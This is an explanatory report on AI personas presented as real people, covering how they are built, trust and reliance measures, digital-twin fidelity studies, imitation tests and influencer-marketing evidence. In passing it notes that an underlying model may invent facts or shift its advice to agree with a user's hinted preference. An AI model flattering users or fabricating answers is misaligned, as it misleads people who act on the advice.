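# Trust in AI that speaks as a known person, and which disclosures correct it

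## What happens when a known person's name is put on a general AI model?

A named persona is a chatbot, voice or video avatar that its makers present as a specific real person (the named person), but whose answers come from a general-purpose AI model (the underlying model). Executives, consultants, professors and newsletter writers now offer named personas to staff, clients and students. It remains unsettled whether people transfer to the software the trust, deference and attachment they have for the person, and whether the software's advice deserves them. Few experiments have used a real person whom the participants already knew, so much of the evidence comes from related settings such as influencer marketing, companion apps and AI advisers with no human name on them.

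Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, started by making a writing aid. According to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), he gave Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, his podcast interviews, his public writing and a body of internal messages, and called the result the "Jeremy Allaire skill". He thought it captured his way of thinking and writing so well that he opened it to Circle's more than 1,000 employees. Allaire told DealBook, in remarks also published in The Star's *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to the AI me* (2026), that staff can consult the skill "before they actually, you know, bring something to me". An employee can therefore drop or change a proposal based on the skill's response before Allaire has heard of it.

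Lenny Rachitsky, who hosts a podcast on product management and writes a newsletter with more than 1.2 million subscribers, sends people who want his advice to Lennybot, a persona he made with the start-up Delphi. It has about 100 conversations a day. Sarah Kessler, writing in The Straits Times, phoned it about an imaginary peanut brittle company. A voice much like Rachitsky's asked who the target customer was, and when Kessler answered "children", it replied that the real target was their parents. The advice is sensible, but a caller can't tell whether it came from anything Rachitsky has written or whether any general model would have offered the same.

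In *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) call the workplace versions "Manager Clone Agents". They describe a range from avatars that only project an executive's presence to assistants that handle approvals and reports. They distinguish these from ordinary office assistants because they combine personalization with a particular manager's authority. Their own evidence comes from workshops in which 23 managers and workers imagined such systems. The press accounts describe products but do not measure whether anyone acted on the answers.

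### How makers build a named persona

The underlying model will answer questions on almost any subject before anyone has mentioned Allaire. The simplest thing a maker can add is a set of written instructions, which the software places ahead of every user's question. In these, the maker typically gives the person's name and biography, tells the model to answer in the first person, describes a tone and lists subjects to avoid. Most of this affects only presentation. The instructions change the persona's judgment only as far as the maker writes judgment into them. For example, "advise founders against raising money before they have paying customers" will change what the persona recommends, but "use short, plain sentences" should change little besides the wording.

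Retrieval goes further by giving the model passages from the person's articles, transcripts and messages. Software indexes these passages by meaning. When someone asks a question, it finds the closest matches and copies them into the model's input before the model answers. This can bring Allaire's actual position into the answer if he has written about the subject. Otherwise, the search returns something loosely related or nothing, and the model fills the gap with roughly what it would have told anyone, in his manner.

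Some makers also train the model further on the person's words, which is called fine-tuning. This adjusts the model's internal numerical weights and can change its phrasing and judgment together, but it is hard to tell from a conversation how much each has changed. A model that has picked up someone's favorite expressions will sound like them even on questions where it reasons differently. How closely the model matches the person has to be measured. In earlier work, agents built from interviews reproduced individuals' attitudes with measurable accuracy.

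In everyday speech, "training" covers all of this. According to The Straits Times, Adam Dorrell, the head of a software company, "trained" a double on about two million words of his content. Allaire "trained" an agent too. But in Anthropic's products, a "skill" is a folder of instructions and files that Claude loads when a task needs it. The name therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that Allaire's version uses instructions and reference documents and doesn't change Claude's weights.

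A cloned voice or face is usually added after the model has written its text. Speech software learns the sound of a voice from recordings and reads the text aloud, and video generators such as HeyGen and Synthesia do the equivalent for a person's appearance. Adding a voice at this stage doesn't improve the advice, though it may strengthen the impression that Rachitsky is giving it. The same is true of the name at the top of the chat window. Researchers can therefore test the effect of identity by keeping the text of an answer fixed and changing only the name or face. Any difference in how many people follow the advice must then come from the identity.

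An AI avatar can also use a person's likeness without imitating their judgment. A marketing executive at the cloud storage company Wasabi used one to address the Tokyo sales team in Japanese. If she wrote or approved the script, the opinions were hers and only the delivery was synthetic, so the avatar was closer to dubbing than to a named persona. The Allaire skill is nearly the reverse, since Allaire does not see each answer before an employee does.

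Harvard Business School's AI professors fall somewhere between. They advise students on start-up ideas, drawing on each professor's own expertise and on the school's wider research and frameworks. A student who hears a recommendation from a professor's avatar may be hearing a colleague's framework, or the underlying model's combination of the professor's ideas with the school's research. If a company moves a persona to a newer underlying model, its answers to questions the person never wrote about may change without the person doing anything, while the name, voice and face stay the same.

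### Impersonation, open AI versions and invented characters

In undisclosed impersonation, users believe that the real person is speaking. A fraudster may have copied the person's voice, or an executive may let a bot answer messages in his or her name without telling the recipients. In either case, an honest notice could in principle correct the mistake. Knowing the person well may not protect users. Comms With AI's *Briefing, 23 November 2026* (2026), from a firm that trains communications staff, reports that an AI clone of its founder fooled the person who knows him best. This is one company's account of one viewer, so it doesn't show how often such clones succeed.

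The Allaire skill and Lennybot are openly AI versions of real people. Users of such tools know they are talking to an AI, and some would rather talk to the person. When Lou Shipley, a senior lecturer at Harvard Business School, offered students his AI double, they wanted to meet him instead. Such users learn nothing new from a "this is AI" notice, but they can still be wrong about whose opinion they are getting and whether it is any good.

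Researchers disagree about what an open version should be allowed to do. In *From Role to Person*, Andersson and Elmqvist (2026) propose "twin agents" that represent an absent colleague's knowledge and perspective, but say these agents should never impersonate the colleague or take actions on the colleague's behalf. The category Hu and colleagues describe, however, includes agents that attend meetings and make decisions. An employee who disagrees with a twin agent can still take the matter to the human, but this is harder when an agent has already acted, for example by approving a budget.

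A virtual influencer is a computer-generated social media character with no real person behind it. The best-known example is Lil Miquela, an Instagram character that a Los Angeles company launched in 2016. People write her lines, but there is no real person whose views they could misreport, and she has no human achievements from which followers could infer competence. Studies of virtual influencers can therefore show whether audiences warm to an artificial character, but they give only indirect evidence about whether trust in a real person transfers to software with that person's name.

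### Trust, reliance, deference and parasocial bonds

Trust, as used here, is the belief that an adviser is able, honest and well-meaning. Reliance is acting on the advice, whether or not a person says they trust it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer, who may distrust an adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best option available, or trust the adviser in general and reject a particular recommendation. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, makes the same distinction. It defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and cites earlier research in which people took AI advice despite reservations about the system.

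People who report more trust in an AI system tend to follow its recommendations somewhat more often. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' ratings of their trust in an AI system and their intention to believe it with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in following. A trust questionnaire would therefore provide some, but limited, evidence of whether a famous name changes behavior. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and concluded that trust scores cannot be used to tell whether people rely on the right advice. These studies concern AI advisers in general, so applying them to a named persona is an inference.

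Deference means replacing one's own judgment with an adviser's because of who one believes the adviser to be. It differs from reliance in the reason for adopting the advice. An employee who adopts the Allaire skill's argument because "that's what Jeremy thinks" has deferred to it, while one who adopts it after checking it against the sales figures has relied on it. The two look the same from the outside, so to distinguish them an experiment has to vary the adviser's identity or ask people for their reasons.

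A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond in which someone feels they know a media figure who does not know them. Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl described it in 1956, writing about radio and television performers whose conversational manner gave audiences a sense of intimacy at a distance. A named persona differs from these performers because it answers. A subscriber who talks with Lennybot gets replies to their own questions in a familiar voice, so the exchange feels mutual, even though Rachitsky himself may know no more about that subscriber than a 1950s television host knew about a viewer. At Circle, the bond is different because Allaire is the employees' actual boss and some of them will have met him. Andersson and Elmqvist point out that when a real colleague stands behind the agent, voicing doubt about its answer has social consequences that doubting an anonymous system does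 not.

Separate evidence is needed to show that attachment raises trust, that trust raises reliance, and that reliance leads to deference. For example, a fan may adore a singer but ignore the singer's views on mortgages.

### Whose view it is, and whether it is right

Someone using a named persona can make two separate mistakes. They can wrongly believe that an answer is what the named person really thinks (misattribution), or they can follow advice too readily or not readily enough, given how often it is right (poor calibration).

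Suppose the Allaire skill tells an employee to delay a product launch by a year. Allaire may really hold that view and be mistaken, so the employee is right to attribute the advice to him but still gets bad advice. Or the underlying model may have made the view up because his writings didn't cover the question, and the advice may happen to be good. An employee rehearsing a pitch needs to know what Allaire will say, even if he is wrong, while one deciding alone whether to delay needs good advice, whether or not it reflects his view.

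Andersson and Elmqvist take attribution apart further. A colleague who doubts a twin agent's answer faces three possible explanations:

- the agent's model of the person is incomplete or inaccurate, which they call a schema gap;
- the colleague does not know what the person thinks on this matter, an epistemic gap;
- the underlying model has failed in one of its usual ways, for example by inventing a fact or telling the user what they want to hear, a model artifact.

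A colleague can't tell the three apart. People can learn where an ordinary AI adviser tends to fail, because they eventually see from the outcomes which answers were wrong. Andersson and Elmqvist argue that twin agents prevent this kind of learning, since colleagues have no independent access to the real person's views. They call the boundary of the agent's errors "structurally unlearnable".

That claim seems too strong. Circle's employees can sometimes ask Allaire the same question afterwards and compare the answers, and Andersson and Elmqvist themselves recommend easy ways of passing doubts back to the real person. The claim fits Lennybot's callers better, since few of them will ever speak to Rachitsky. The argument also comes from design discussions about an unfinished system, with no data from users. Even so, its most practical point holds. An interface could show users whether it is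 relaying something the person wrote or inferring what the person would think, which a general notice of AI involvement doesn't do.

### Two rates for appropriate reliance

Calibration needs a measure that does not simply reward people for following more. Schemmer and colleagues built one from a three-step procedure. The participant makes a decision alone, then sees the AI's advice, then decides again. They discard the cases where the participant's first answer already matched the advice, because agreement at the end of such a case could mean reliance or mere coincidence. Two groups of cases remain, and each yields a rate:

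- acceptance of right advice = cases where the user was wrong, the advice was right and the user switched ÷ all cases where the user was wrong and the advice was right;
- resistance to wrong advice = cases where the user was right, the advice was wrong and the user held firm ÷ all cases where the user was right and the advice was wrong.

The two rates are called relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Both run from 0 to 1, and a user who scored 1 on both would take every useful correction and no harmful one. The combination is called "appropriate reliance" only when the human with advice outperforms both the human alone and the AI alone.

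In one experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right on exactly half of the sixteen reviews chosen. Without explanations, participants accepted right advice in 30% of the cases where they had first been wrong, and resisted wrong advice in 72% of the cases where they had first been right. Their accuracy went from 55.5% before advice to 53.9% after it. When the AI also highlighted the words that had most influenced its verdict, acceptance of right advice rose to 39%, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and resistance to wrong advice changed little, at about 69%. Average trust was nearly the same in both groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so measuring only trust would have missed the change. Neither group met the researchers' standard for appropriate reliance, because even the group with explanations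 did not do significantly better than people working alone.

Of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, ten used the two rates and another ten used an older method based only on the final decision. The older method counts a user who was wrong from the start, received wrong advice and stayed wrong as over-relying on the AI, although the advice may have changed nothing. The two rates are better for studying a named persona because they isolate the cases where the adviser could have changed someone's mind. The 30% and 72% cannot be assumed to hold for a named persona, since the adviser in the hotel experiment had no name, face or history with the participants.

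### Why more trust is not better calibration

A familiar name can change how many answers a user gets right, even when the adviser's answers stay the same. Suppose a user and an adviser disagree in 60 cases, with the adviser right in 40 and the user right in 20. A user who follows half the advice in each group gains 20 correct answers and loses 10, a net gain of 10. If a well-liked name raises that share to 75% in both groups, the user gains 30 and loses 15, a net gain of 15, so the name appears to have helped.

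If the adviser is instead right in 20 of the disputed cases and wrong in 40, following half the advice brings 10 gains and 20 losses, a net of −10. With the familiar name, the net falls to −15.

| How the user follows advice | Adviser right in 40, wrong in 20 | Adviser right in 20, wrong in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of all advice | +5 | −5 |
| 50% of all advice | +10 | −10 |
| 75% of all advice | +15 | −15 |
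| 75% of right advice, 25% of wrong advice | +25 | +5 |

In general, if G is the number of cases where advice could help, L is the number where it could hurt, and the user follows a share f of both, the net result is f × (G − L). Raising f enlarges the net gain or loss but can't turn a loss into a gain. Lowering f, as a stern warning might, reduces the harm from a bad adviser and the help from a good one at the same rate. The user in the last row has learned to tell the cases apart, and comes out ahead even with the adviser who is usually wrong. With acceptance rate a for helpful advice and resistance rate s for harmful advice, the net result becomes a × G − (1 − s) × L.

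Real interventions have produced results like those in the undiscriminating rows of the table. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples were associated with more acceptance of right advice than explanations that only listed the important features, and with less resistance to wrong advice than no explanation. The intervals were wide, from 0.3% to 32.9% for the rise and from 1.0% to 24.6% for the fall. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding written explanations improved overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on whether people followed advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, and the researchers warn against taking the gain as evidence that people could better tell the two apart. Neither study involved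 a known person, but they show that making an adviser more persuasive can improve an overall score without improving users' ability to discriminate. A familiar name could plausibly have the same effect.

A name could also help users if they treated it as information about where the advice is likely to be good. An employee might sensibly follow the Allaire skill on stablecoin rules and ignore it on knee surgery. But the skill can answer both questions in the same confident tone. Even on stablecoins, users can't tell from the name whether a given answer rests on something Allaire wrote or on the underlying model's guess.

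All of this assumes that someone knows which advice was right, as was the case with the hotel reviews. Many questions people bring to an admired person, such as whether to leave a job or forgive a business partner, have no known answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes that personal and moral questions may have no single objectively correct answer, and that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can make people examine its reasoning less closely. Nobody can compute the two rates for such questions, but it still makes sense to ask whether Rachitsky would have given that advice.

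## How closely does such an AI match the person's own judgment?

To find out whether Rachitsky would have given the same advice as Lennybot, someone could ask each the same questions separately and compare the answers. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for professional work, recommends a test of this kind. It separates professional competence, which is the quality of the work, from personal fidelity, which concerns whose judgment the system represents. The test should use "held-out" cases, which are decisions that the system's makers did not feed into it. The survey also proposes comparing the persona with an ordinary AI agent that knows the person's preferences. If the persona predicts the person's decisions no better than that agent does, it hasn't captured how the person judges.

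The largest studies of this question used ordinary survey participants, because researchers can question them repeatedly. Researchers call the AI systems modeled on these participants "digital twins" or "agents". Any conclusion about a famous adviser's persona is an inference from these studies.

### Agents built from two-hour interviews

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the most encouraging result. The researchers recruited 1,052 Americans, and an AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours about their life and views. To make each agent, the researchers put one person's whole transcript, averaging about 6,500 words, in a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. The people and their agents then answered the same questions, including 177 from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey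 of attitudes and behavior.

The agents chose the same option as their humans 68.85% of the time, where random guessing would have scored about 27%. But people are not fully consistent either. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only 81.25% of the time. Park and colleagues therefore divided one figure by the other:

normalized accuracy = agent's agreement with the person ÷ person's agreement with themselves = 68.85 ÷ 81.25 ≈ 0.85

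A score of 1 would mean that the agent predicts a person's answers as well as the person repeats them. The often-quoted 85% is a score of 0.85 on this measure, and the agents that earned it got about 69 answers in 100 right. Agents that knew only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, so most of the score could be achieved without an interview.

The interviews helped less with behavior. Participants also played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. The interview-based agents predicted people's choices no better than the demographic ones did. In a later version of the paper, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, none of the prompted agents did better than predicting the average choice for everyone. The researchers suggest that interviews may reveal people's values and self-understanding but not how these turn into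 behavior when there are incentives. An executive's podcast interviews could plausibly be a weak guide to what the executive would do for the same reason.

The later version also estimates that the transcripts contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring it for about another four in ten. For the remaining half, the model had to rely on general knowledge about people.

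### What a correlation of 0.20 means

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found a much weaker match. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and preferences. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring by algorithm and sharing misinformation, and registered 164 outcomes in advance. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 all of each person's earlier answers and had it answer the new questions as that person.

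Accuracy here is one minus the average distance between the AI twin's answer and the human's, as a share of the scale's range. If the human answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. The correlation between the humans' answers and their twins' answers, calculated separately for each outcome, shows whether people who score higher than others have twins who also score higher.

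| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Such an AI matches the person's own answers with about 75% accuracy, but random answers reach 63%. Giving a model hundreds of answers about a person made it 1.4 percentage points more accurate than a model that knew nothing about them, and not detectably more accurate than one given 14 demographic facts.

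The correlation improved, but only to 0.197. Squared, that means the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people. If the answers follow a bell-shaped distribution, the twins of two randomly chosen people will put them in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was much higher for some outcomes, such as 0.555 for a question about feeling a lack of control. It tended to be lower for political questions and for those where one answer looks more respectable. Peng and colleagues also tried other settings and other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best average correlation was 0.232.

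### Why both results can hold

Park and colleagues also report correlations much higher than 0.20, but they calculated them across questions for one person at a time, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across people for one question at a time. Suppose three founders rate three proposals from 1 to 7. All of them like answering complaints within a day, are lukewarm about raising prices and dislike firing a third of the staff. A model with no information about any of them can answer 7, 4 and 1 each time, and its answers will rise and fall with every founder's. But those answers don't show which founder is keenest on raising prices, and someone who wants a particular founder's advice needs the model to capture such differences.

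Common opinions raise simple agreement scores in the same way. Researchers have measured both accuracy and correlation for twins from the Twin-2K-500 dataset. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that an earlier test found an average accuracy of 71.7%, about 88% of the level at which people repeat their own answers. That is close to Park and colleagues' main figure, but twins of the same people reached a correlation of only 0.20 on new questions. Part of the gap arises because the 0.20 isn't adjusted for people's inconsistency, which no model could predict, and because the new studies were further from the information the twins had been given.

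Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' answers were, on average, closer to those of the same model with no information about anyone (a distance of 0.175) than to those of the people they stood for (0.252). The twins' answers varied less than the humans' answers in 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins also tended to be better informed, more rational and more comfortable with algorithmic hiring than their human counterparts. If named personas also lean toward the model's default answers, two executives' personas on the same underlying model will agree more often than the executives do.

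An AI agent can match its own human more closely than it matches a generic agent. In the later version of their paper, Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 both the interview and a person's survey answers. The agents matched their own human on 73% of questions and a generic agent on 64%, while people matched themselves on 80%. Agents with only demographic facts matched the generic agent more often (75%) than their own human (61%). This is the best evidence that a current model with rich material can represent an individual and not just a type, but it comes from standard survey questions and from material that researchers collected for the purpose.

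With interviews alone, accuracy was 69.4%, barely above the 68.85% in 2024, though the two versions may not have used exactly the same questions. Better information about the person may therefore matter more than a better model. Rachitsky has published far more than 6,500 words on product management, so Lennybot could well do better than any of these agents on that subject. On a subject he has never discussed, its answers may match his views little better than guesses based on a short biography.

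### Recognizing an imitation

Users of a persona notice whether an answer sounds right rather than calculating correlations. In *Identity from the Outside*, a conceptual paper on AI clones, Brunet (2026) points out that a system can be convincingly human without resembling anyone in particular, and that a stranger, a colleague and a spouse would each test it differently.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, built several imitations of one volunteer from ten years of private messages. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real replies and the imitations by how likely each seemed to be genuine. Five strangers did the same after reading a short profile. The friends ranked the real replies first most often. The strangers preferred an imitation that searched the volunteer's old messages but used a model without fine-tuning,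 a type the friends found among the least convincing.

One question was whether the volunteer preferred big cities or small ones. The volunteer chose big cities because of the people one meets there. A version fine-tuned on the messages but unable to search them replied casually that it was a tough choice and both had their appeal, then asked what the other person thought. Overall, fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, while searching the old messages helped most with opinions and preferences. Systems that did both performed best. The study had one volunteer and used a small model (Qwen2.5-7B), so the gap between acquaintances and strangers may be narrower with today's systems.

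*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, on a harder task called the Personal Imitation Game. Friends who had known the lead author for between 2 and 13 years chatted with two hidden players and had to say which one was him. They chose him over the AI system in 13 of 20 rounds, and chose the system over a human friend imitating him in 7 of 10. Neither result differs detectably from chance, because with so few rounds a detectable difference would have required at least 15 of 20 or 9 of 10. The first result also doesn't show that the system was indistinguishable from him, since the true rate at which friends pick him could be anywhere from 43% to 82%. People are also hard to recognize over text chat. In an all-human version with other groups of friends, players found the right person in only 17 of 30 rounds.

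The friends' explanations are more informative than the scores. Of the seven who took the system for the author, five cited his writing style. Others found the style overdone, with too many emojis and the same opening phrase three times. One thought the real author would have been "more proactive". Another called the players incompetent and was suspicious when the system didn't react, because the author "would've pushed back". The researchers had told the model to stay on topic, which may have caused some of this. An employee who rehearses a proposal with the Allaire skill needs it to object where Allaire would, and a persona can fail to do that even when it gets his vocabulary right.

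In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, collected four machine answers to each, and asked readers to pick out the human answer from the five. Experts on Dennett chose correctly 51% of the time and readers of philosophy blogs 48%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Ordinary participants, who only had to identify a human philosopher's answer, did about as well as guessing.

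Lay readers accepted some answers that the experts rejected as unlike Dennett. But on two of the ten questions, even the experts preferred a machine answer to Dennett's. The experts could also always compare the machine answers with Dennett's real one, which users of a named persona cannot do.

### Authentic answers with different content

An AI imitation of a well-known person can seem more authentic than the person's own words. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, took audience questions and real answers from *Question Time*, a BBC political debate program. GPT-4 Turbo then answered the same questions while impersonating each of 112 panelists. Besides its training data, it had only the first paragraph of the panelist's Wikipedia article. A representative sample of 948 British adults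 rated the answers without knowing that AI had written some of them. They judged the imitations more authentic than the real answers. The difference was large when people saw one answer at a time and small when they saw the two side by side.

Raters gave real answers lower authenticity scores when the researchers attached them to the wrong public figure, so they evidently had some idea of what each speaker might say. But a plausible answer fit that idea as well as a true one did. Raters judged about half of the imitations to differ in content from what the speaker had really said, and their authenticity ratings had almost no relationship to whether the content matched.

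Herbold and colleagues examined 50 of the pairs that differed. In 13 of them, the imitation took a different position from the real person, which suggests a rate of about 13% across all the answers. In another 14, only the imitation addressed the question. The panelists were speaking live, and Herbold conceded to 404 Media, in *Scientists Asked AI to Impersonate 112 Public Figures*, that the setting was "a bit unfair" to them on coherence. A politician who dodges a question on television may also seem less authentic than a model that answers it. The 13% is still a problem for someone who wants to know where the politician stands.

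The 13% is less reassuring than it might seem given how little the model had to work with, because a Wikipedia paragraph usually gives a politician's party, and the party's position on a topical question is often well known. Reproducing that position is no more personal than the demographic predictions in the survey studies. The harder cases are those where a politician breaks with the party or an executive disagrees with the rest of the industry, and people have most reason to ask for that person's view in those cases.

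### Why fans may be easily misled

Guo and colleagues' experiment shows that strangers are easy to satisfy. It is less clear that knowing more about someone steadily improves detection. In the Personal Imitation Game, closer friends chose no better than more distant ones, though with so few games a real difference could have gone unnoticed. Among the *Question Time* raters who said they knew a speaker well, the pattern of authenticity ratings was almost the same as in the whole sample. These raters are the closest any of these studies comes to testing fans. Knowing a person from television may therefore offer much less protection than years of friendship.

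Fans are limited as judges of a persona, because they learned the public figure's catchphrases and stated opinions from the same podcasts and articles that its makers fed into it. A listener who tests Lennybot on a favorite episode is checking it where it is most likely to be right, because the software can look up the passage. When Rachitsky has said nothing on a subject, the underlying model fills in an answer, and the listener has nothing to compare it with. Fans who have seen Lennybot get an episode right may well trust these filled-in answers more than they should. Allaire's colleagues are better placed to judge, because some of them have watched him make decisions that he never wrote about.

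Nobody seems to have tested this directly. An experiment could ask fans, colleagues and strangers to judge a persona's answers. The person's view would be public on half the questions, and the person would have answered the other half only in private, for the researchers. If the argument is right, fans should judge the answers to the public questions nearly as well as colleagues do, and the answers to the private questions nearly as badly as strangers do.

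### Can users learn where a persona goes wrong?

When a person has published their view, users can check a doubtful answer against it. An employee who doubts the Allaire skill's answer on stablecoin reserves can look up what Allaire has written. If the two disagree, the employee's ignorance of Allaire's view can't be the explanation, and the fault lies in the model of Allaire or in Claude. In such cases, Andersson and Elmqvist are wrong to claim that users can't learn whether a doubtful answer comes from an incomplete model of the person, the users' own ignorance of the person's view or an ordinary error of the underlying model. They do grant that tracing an answer to something the person wrote would reveal gaps in the agent's model of the person, which is the reason to disclose where each answer comes from.

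Circle's employees can sometimes check the Allaire skill's answers by asking Allaire himself, but this check is less conclusive. One mismatch proves little, because people are not fully consistent. Park and colleagues' participants contradicted themselves on almost a fifth of the questions within two weeks. Brunet argues that a clone should match the range of answers a person might give, not one particular answer. An employee would therefore need to compare several answers before concluding that the skill misrepresents Allaire, which people who work with him have the opportunity to do.

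Users who can't reach the person can still test the persona by asking the underlying model the same question with no persona attached. Peng and colleagues did the equivalent when they compared their twins with a model given no information about anyone. If plain Claude makes the same recommendation in different words, Allaire's materials probably contributed little to it, although he may still agree with it. A user can also ask the persona the same question twice, hinting at opposite preferences. If the recommendation changes to match the hint, the likely cause is the model's tendency to agree with users.

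Organizations can test a persona more systematically than individuals can. A company could collect fifty decisions that its chief executive has already made, keep them out of the persona's materials, and tell staff on which subjects the persona got them right. Peng and colleagues found that twins do worse on political questions. Andersson and Elmqvist consider this kind of knowledge out of reach. The finding describes twins on average, though, so it can't show whether any single answer is faithful.

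Their claim does hold when the question is new and nobody can reach the person being imitated. Dennett died in April 2024. His books establish much of what he thought about consciousness, but no one can check what an imitation of him says about an argument published since his death. Most of Lennybot's callers are in much the same position, and their best guide to such an answer would be how closely the persona has matched Rachitsky on similar questions that he did answer.

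## What does influencer marketing show about liking someone and taking their advice?

Most of Lennybot's callers can't check how closely it matches Rachitsky, but they may follow its advice anyway because they like him. Marketing researchers have long studied whether people buy a product because someone they admire recommends it. Their evidence applies to named personas only by inference, because a shampoo advertisement differs from career advice and marketing studies rarely record whether the product was any good. Two recent experiments are more relevant because they used what participants believed was an AI copy of a real influencer.

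### How fondness could lead to compliance

According to source credibility theory, which dates from the 1950s, people judge the speaker as well as the message. *Effects of Product Type on Persuasion Mechanisms of Human and Virtual Influencers* (Rejón-Guardia, Palomas-Gómez and Molinillo, 2026) divides credibility into expertise, trustworthiness and attractiveness. Someone who can't assess a camera may take a professional photographer's advice because they believe the photographer knows about cameras and has no motive to lie. That is sensible if both beliefs are true. But the photographer's good looks don't make the advice any better, even if they make people more receptive to it.

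Researchers often combine expertise, honesty and attractiveness in one score. *Influencer Marketing Effectiveness* (Pan, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Durham University, used a credibility questionnaire with items on whether an influencer is experienced, honest and "quite pretty". A high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people think the advice is sound.

A second explanation is meaning transfer. The public associates a celebrity with a quality such as elegance or toughness. An advertisement extends that association to a watch, and the buyer hopes to acquire some of the quality by wearing it. The buyer doesn't have to believe that the celebrity knows anything about watches. Marketing professor Shailendra Pratap Jain says in the Foster School of Business' *Are Influencers Effective Marketers?* that a celebrity's personal brand can carry over to luxury or aspirational products in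 this way.

The third route is the parasocial bond. Influencers encourage it by talking about their own lives and addressing followers directly, and their recommendations can then feel like a friend's. Rejón-Guardia and colleagues distinguish this bond from identification, in which followers see their own values or lifestyle in the influencer. They describe identification as a fairly stable judgment and the bond as an emotional response that varies more with the situation.

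These routes give a Lennybot caller different reasons to follow its advice. Rachitsky's expertise is a good reason if it shaped the answer, but not if the underlying model filled a gap in his writing. His public image and the caller's fondness for him come with his name and voice, no matter how the software produced the answer.

### How large the effects are

The largest body of experimental evidence is in *A Meta-analysis of the Effectiveness of Social Media Influencers* (Barari, Eisend and Jain, 2025), which combined 135 experiments from 71 papers. Influencers increased both engagement (likes, comments, shares and word of mouth) and purchase intention (how likely people say they are to buy). Overall, they did better than brands' own posts, virtual influencers and celebrities. Jain told the Foster School that the advantage over celebrities was in engagement, and that the two were essentially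 tied on purchase intention.

Adding an influencer seems to help an advertisement only slightly on average. A separate pooled analysis of 17 experiments, with 8,385 participants, found that influencers' advertisements produced attitudes and intentions 0.16 standard deviations more favorable than brands' own advertisements did. If the scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, a random person who saw the influencer's version would score higher than a random person who saw the brand's about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the influencer made no difference. The same researchers compared influencers with celebrities in 23 experiments and found a difference of 0.07 standard deviations, which they could not distinguish from zero.

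Fame also seems to persuade less than some plainer signals of quality. An earlier review by Knoll and Matthes, summarized in the web appendix to *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Social Media Influencers*, found that celebrity endorsements worked better than no endorsement but worse than quality seals, awards or an endorsement from another brand. If the same holds for advice, a persona's record of correct answers might persuade users more than its famous name does, though nobody has shown this for named personas.

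Pan's thesis includes a meta-analysis of 251 studies of human influencers, most of them correlational. It reports the correlation between ratings of an influencer's credibility and each outcome, corrected for imprecise questionnaires.

| Outcome | Samples | People | Correlation with credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 89 | 29,576 | 0.55 |
| Engagement | 62 | 26,156 | 0.49 |
| Purchase intention | 86 | 39,132 | 0.51 |
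| Purchase behavior | 21 | 8,162 | 0.49 |
| Sales | 1 | 417 | 0.09 |

The correlation of 0.51 and the difference of 0.16 standard deviations can't be compared directly because they measure different things. The correlation means that credibility ratings account for about 26% of the variation in purchase intention, so people who find an influencer credible also tend to say they will buy. The difference comes from experiments and measures how much intentions change, on average, when a researcher puts an influencer in the advertisement. The correlation could be high even if the influencer persuaded nobody, because people who already like a brand may think well of anyone who recommends it.

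Pan also tested credibility in a single statistical model alongside the value of the posts, followers' identification with the influencer, the influencer's fit with the brand and several other factors. Credibility still had modest effects on attitude (0.19) and engagement (0.17), but no significant effect on purchase intention. Much of the 0.51 may therefore reflect factors correlated with credibility.

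Purchase intention is a useful but imperfect predictor of buying. Across six samples with 1,922 people, Pan found a correlation of 0.68 between intention and purchase behavior, which means intention explained less than half of the variation in purchases. There is much less evidence on sales. The correlation of 0.09 between credibility and sales comes from one sample (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.18). Barari and colleagues left actual purchases out of their analysis because earlier studies had mostly measured intentions.

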